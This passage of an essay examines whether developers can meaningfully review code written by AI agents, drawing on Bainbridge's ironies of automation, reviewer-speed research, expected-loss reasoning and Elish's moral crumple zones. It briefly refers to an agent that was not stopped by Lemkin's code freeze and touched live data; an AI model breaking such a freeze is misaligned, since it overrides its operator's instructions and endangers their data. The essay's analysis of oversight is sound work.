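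Compilers and popular libraries also have many users, so a fault tends to show up in many programs until somebody reports it and the maintainers can fix it for everyone. Some compiler developers back their changes with proofs. A developer who doesn't read the compiler's output is therefore relying on a lot of checking by other people. A login page that an agent wrote this morning has had no other users who could find its faults.

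Part of the objection to AI-written code also applies to the ordinary use of libraries. Long before agents, developers were trusting library code they hadn't read, without the guarantees a compiler gives. They install many libraries that have few users and vague documentation. They also misuse good ones, as thousands of Android apps with faulty encryption showed.

Farcic's approach also depends on what an interface can reveal. The flawed login has a good interface, which takes a name and password and returns a yes or no, but it doesn't reveal the flaw. An agent can produce a tidy interface as easily as tidy documentation.

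Limits are more promising, provided the computer enforces them, which it did not do with Lemkin's code freeze. If the developer gives the login page a database account that can read user records but can't change or delete anything, the page can't wipe the database through that account, whatever code the AI writes. The developer understands this limit, chose it deliberately, and doesn't have to read the code to know that it holds.

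Even an enforced limit allows some harm. The page has to read Maria's record to log her in, so the read-only account doesn't stop a stranger from logging in as Maria. The developer can rule that out only by thinking of it, either while reading the code or when stating a property for a tool to check.

### Does approval become a formality?

Bainbridge gives reasons to doubt that people can supervise work they no longer do for long. Designers automate a process because they find the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, mostly watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong. People learn a process by controlling it and seeing what happens, so those who only watch gradually lose the ability to take over. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her time were relying on skills they had gained from manual control, and that later generations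 wouldn't have them. Most senior reviewers today likewise learned by writing code themselves.

Bainbridge's more basic objection is that if designers bring in a computer because it decides better than people do, a person can't check its decisions by making them again. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, which she called "an impossible task". Managers made operators log instrument readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "Approve" seems even easier to do absent-mindedly.

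Some of this doesn't apply well to code. Bainbridge's operators had to follow a process while it ran, whereas a diff doesn't change, so the reader can take as long as they need. Checking can also be much easier than doing. Proof checkers rely on this, and anyone can see whether a list is in alphabetical order without knowing how the program sorted it. The task is impossible only where nobody has an easier way to check the work than redoing it.

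So a lot depends on whether reviewers have time. Depierre (2026), a sceptic about AI coding tools, thinks they don't. *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* draws on research into reviews of human-written code, which found that reviewers' attention fades after about an hour and that few reviews faster than 400 lines an hour are good at finding defects. Depierre guesses that a developer could review this intensively for 10 to 40 hours a week, with most people near the bottom of that range.

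That gives 4,000 to 16,000 properly reviewed lines a week, or 11% to 44% of the 36,000 that the developer with three agents in the earlier example received in five days at 7,200 a day. The numbers are rough, and Depierre found no research on how long reviewers need to recover between sessions. The introduction to the DevOps Paradox episode puts reviewing speed at about 40 lines a minute, or 2,400 an hour, which is six times Depierre's limit. Developers who say they review everything may therefore be reading at very different speeds.

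Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to keep up their skills. She also suggested that if they have to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when a faster method exists. The developers in Huang and colleagues' study did something similar by letting agents take only a few steps at a time. Working in small steps goes against the economic pressure that Branwen describes, and people who are paid by the number of changes they merge may not keep it up. Still, nine of those 13 developers were reading every change, so approval doesn't have to become a formality.

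### Does it depend on what a mistake would cost?

A third view is that people don't need to exercise the same judgment over everything. As in the earlier algebra, let p be the chance of a flaw and d the chance of catching it, and let L be the loss if a flaw gets through. On this view, a review is worth doing if p × d × L is greater than the value of the time and effort it takes.

Suppose a review takes 45 minutes, p is 0.3 and d is 0.5. If the program renames photos and the owner has a backup, a mistake might cost half an hour. The review would save four and a half minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing. If the program is a login page for thousands of people, and a break-in would cost 200 hours of work, the review saves 30 hours on average. (All these numbers are invented, and hours of work are a poor measure of what a leak does to the people whose data it exposes.)

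Suppose a non-programmer reviews the same login page, with d at 0.01. Reading the code saves 36 minutes on average and takes 45, so it still isn't worth their time. But it would be a bad mistake to conclude that the page is fine to publish, because the expected loss is 60 hours. The person needs a reviewer or tool with a higher d, or must keep L small by not letting strangers use the page.

It also depends on whether people can undo the mistake. Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial plants. She thought an automatic shutdown was enough if stopping the process was simple and cheap, but that nobody should build a plant without a reliable automatic response if a failure could develop within seconds and have unacceptable consequences.

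Developers keep old versions of their code and can restore one in a minute, but this doesn't undo a leak of phone numbers or recall an email sent to every customer. It also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Crashes are easy to notice, but a stranger can read a database for months undetected.

This view seems right when people know the stakes, but they don't always. Lemkin, for example, didn't know that his experiments touched live data. Someone who can't judge a piece of code often can't tell what it could damage.

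### Where blame and control come apart

A person's approval can matter even if it doesn't improve the code, because it means someone can be held responsible. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, cites a 1979 IBM slide warning that a computer can't be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. But requiring a person's approval provides accountability without necessarily giving that person control.

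Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which this happened. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish's examples include these:

| Accident | What the person at the controls did | What other people had done |
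|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant, 1979 | Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor | Designers gave the control room no direct reading of a crucial water level, and managers kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe |
| Air France Flight 447, 2009 | A pilot raised the nose of a stalling plane, and 228 people died | Airbus knew that ice could block the speed sensors, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane |
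| Uber test car, 2018 | The safety driver was looking down when the car killed a pedestrian | The car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it, were switched off while Uber's software was driving |

Elish criticizes news coverage for focusing on the nearest person and paying far less attention to the designers, managers and regulators. Elish doesn't claim that the people blamed did nothing wrong, or that automation is a bad idea, since it has made flying much safer overall. The nearest person isn't always blamed, though. When software faults in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer. The operators had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had months to look for causes before the story became public.

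A developer who has to merge 24 agent changes a day could end up in the same position as the safety driver. The developer's name is on the approval, even though their manager set the pace, the tool's maker chose the default permissions, and the AI company trained the model. Lovable's view of who must protect an app's data puts its customers in a similar position.

Open-source projects are better placed to hold contributors responsible for AI-written code because volunteers choose how much to submit. If a company adopted the same rule while demanding 24 changes a day, its developers would be responsible for the code but unable to submit less. Wagner et al. (2025) list questions that could reveal this problem, such as which options people have, what information they get, and whether they have enough time.

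People can also escape blame they deserve. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term agency laundering for hiding one's own responsibility behind a technology. A developer does this by saying "the AI wrote it" about thirty lines of payment code that they could have read in a spare hour but didn't. So does a manager who says that a human reviewed every change, knowing that nobody had time to.

Holding people responsible doesn't reliably make them feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those who had one. Feelings aren't a measure of performance, but people seem unlikely to take great care over a decision they don't think is theirs.

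The law can make the gap worse. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for otherwise automatic systems whose results a person rubber-stamps. One of his examples is self-driving cars, whose drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, far too long in most emergencies. He argues that the driver is there largely to reassure the public and so that somebody is liable. Some laws restrict fully automated decisions about people, and Wagner worries that they stop applying once a person signs off, however little that person could do. Accepting code usually isn't the kind of decision these laws cover, but a company whose developers approve changes they had no time to read can also claim that a human was in charge.
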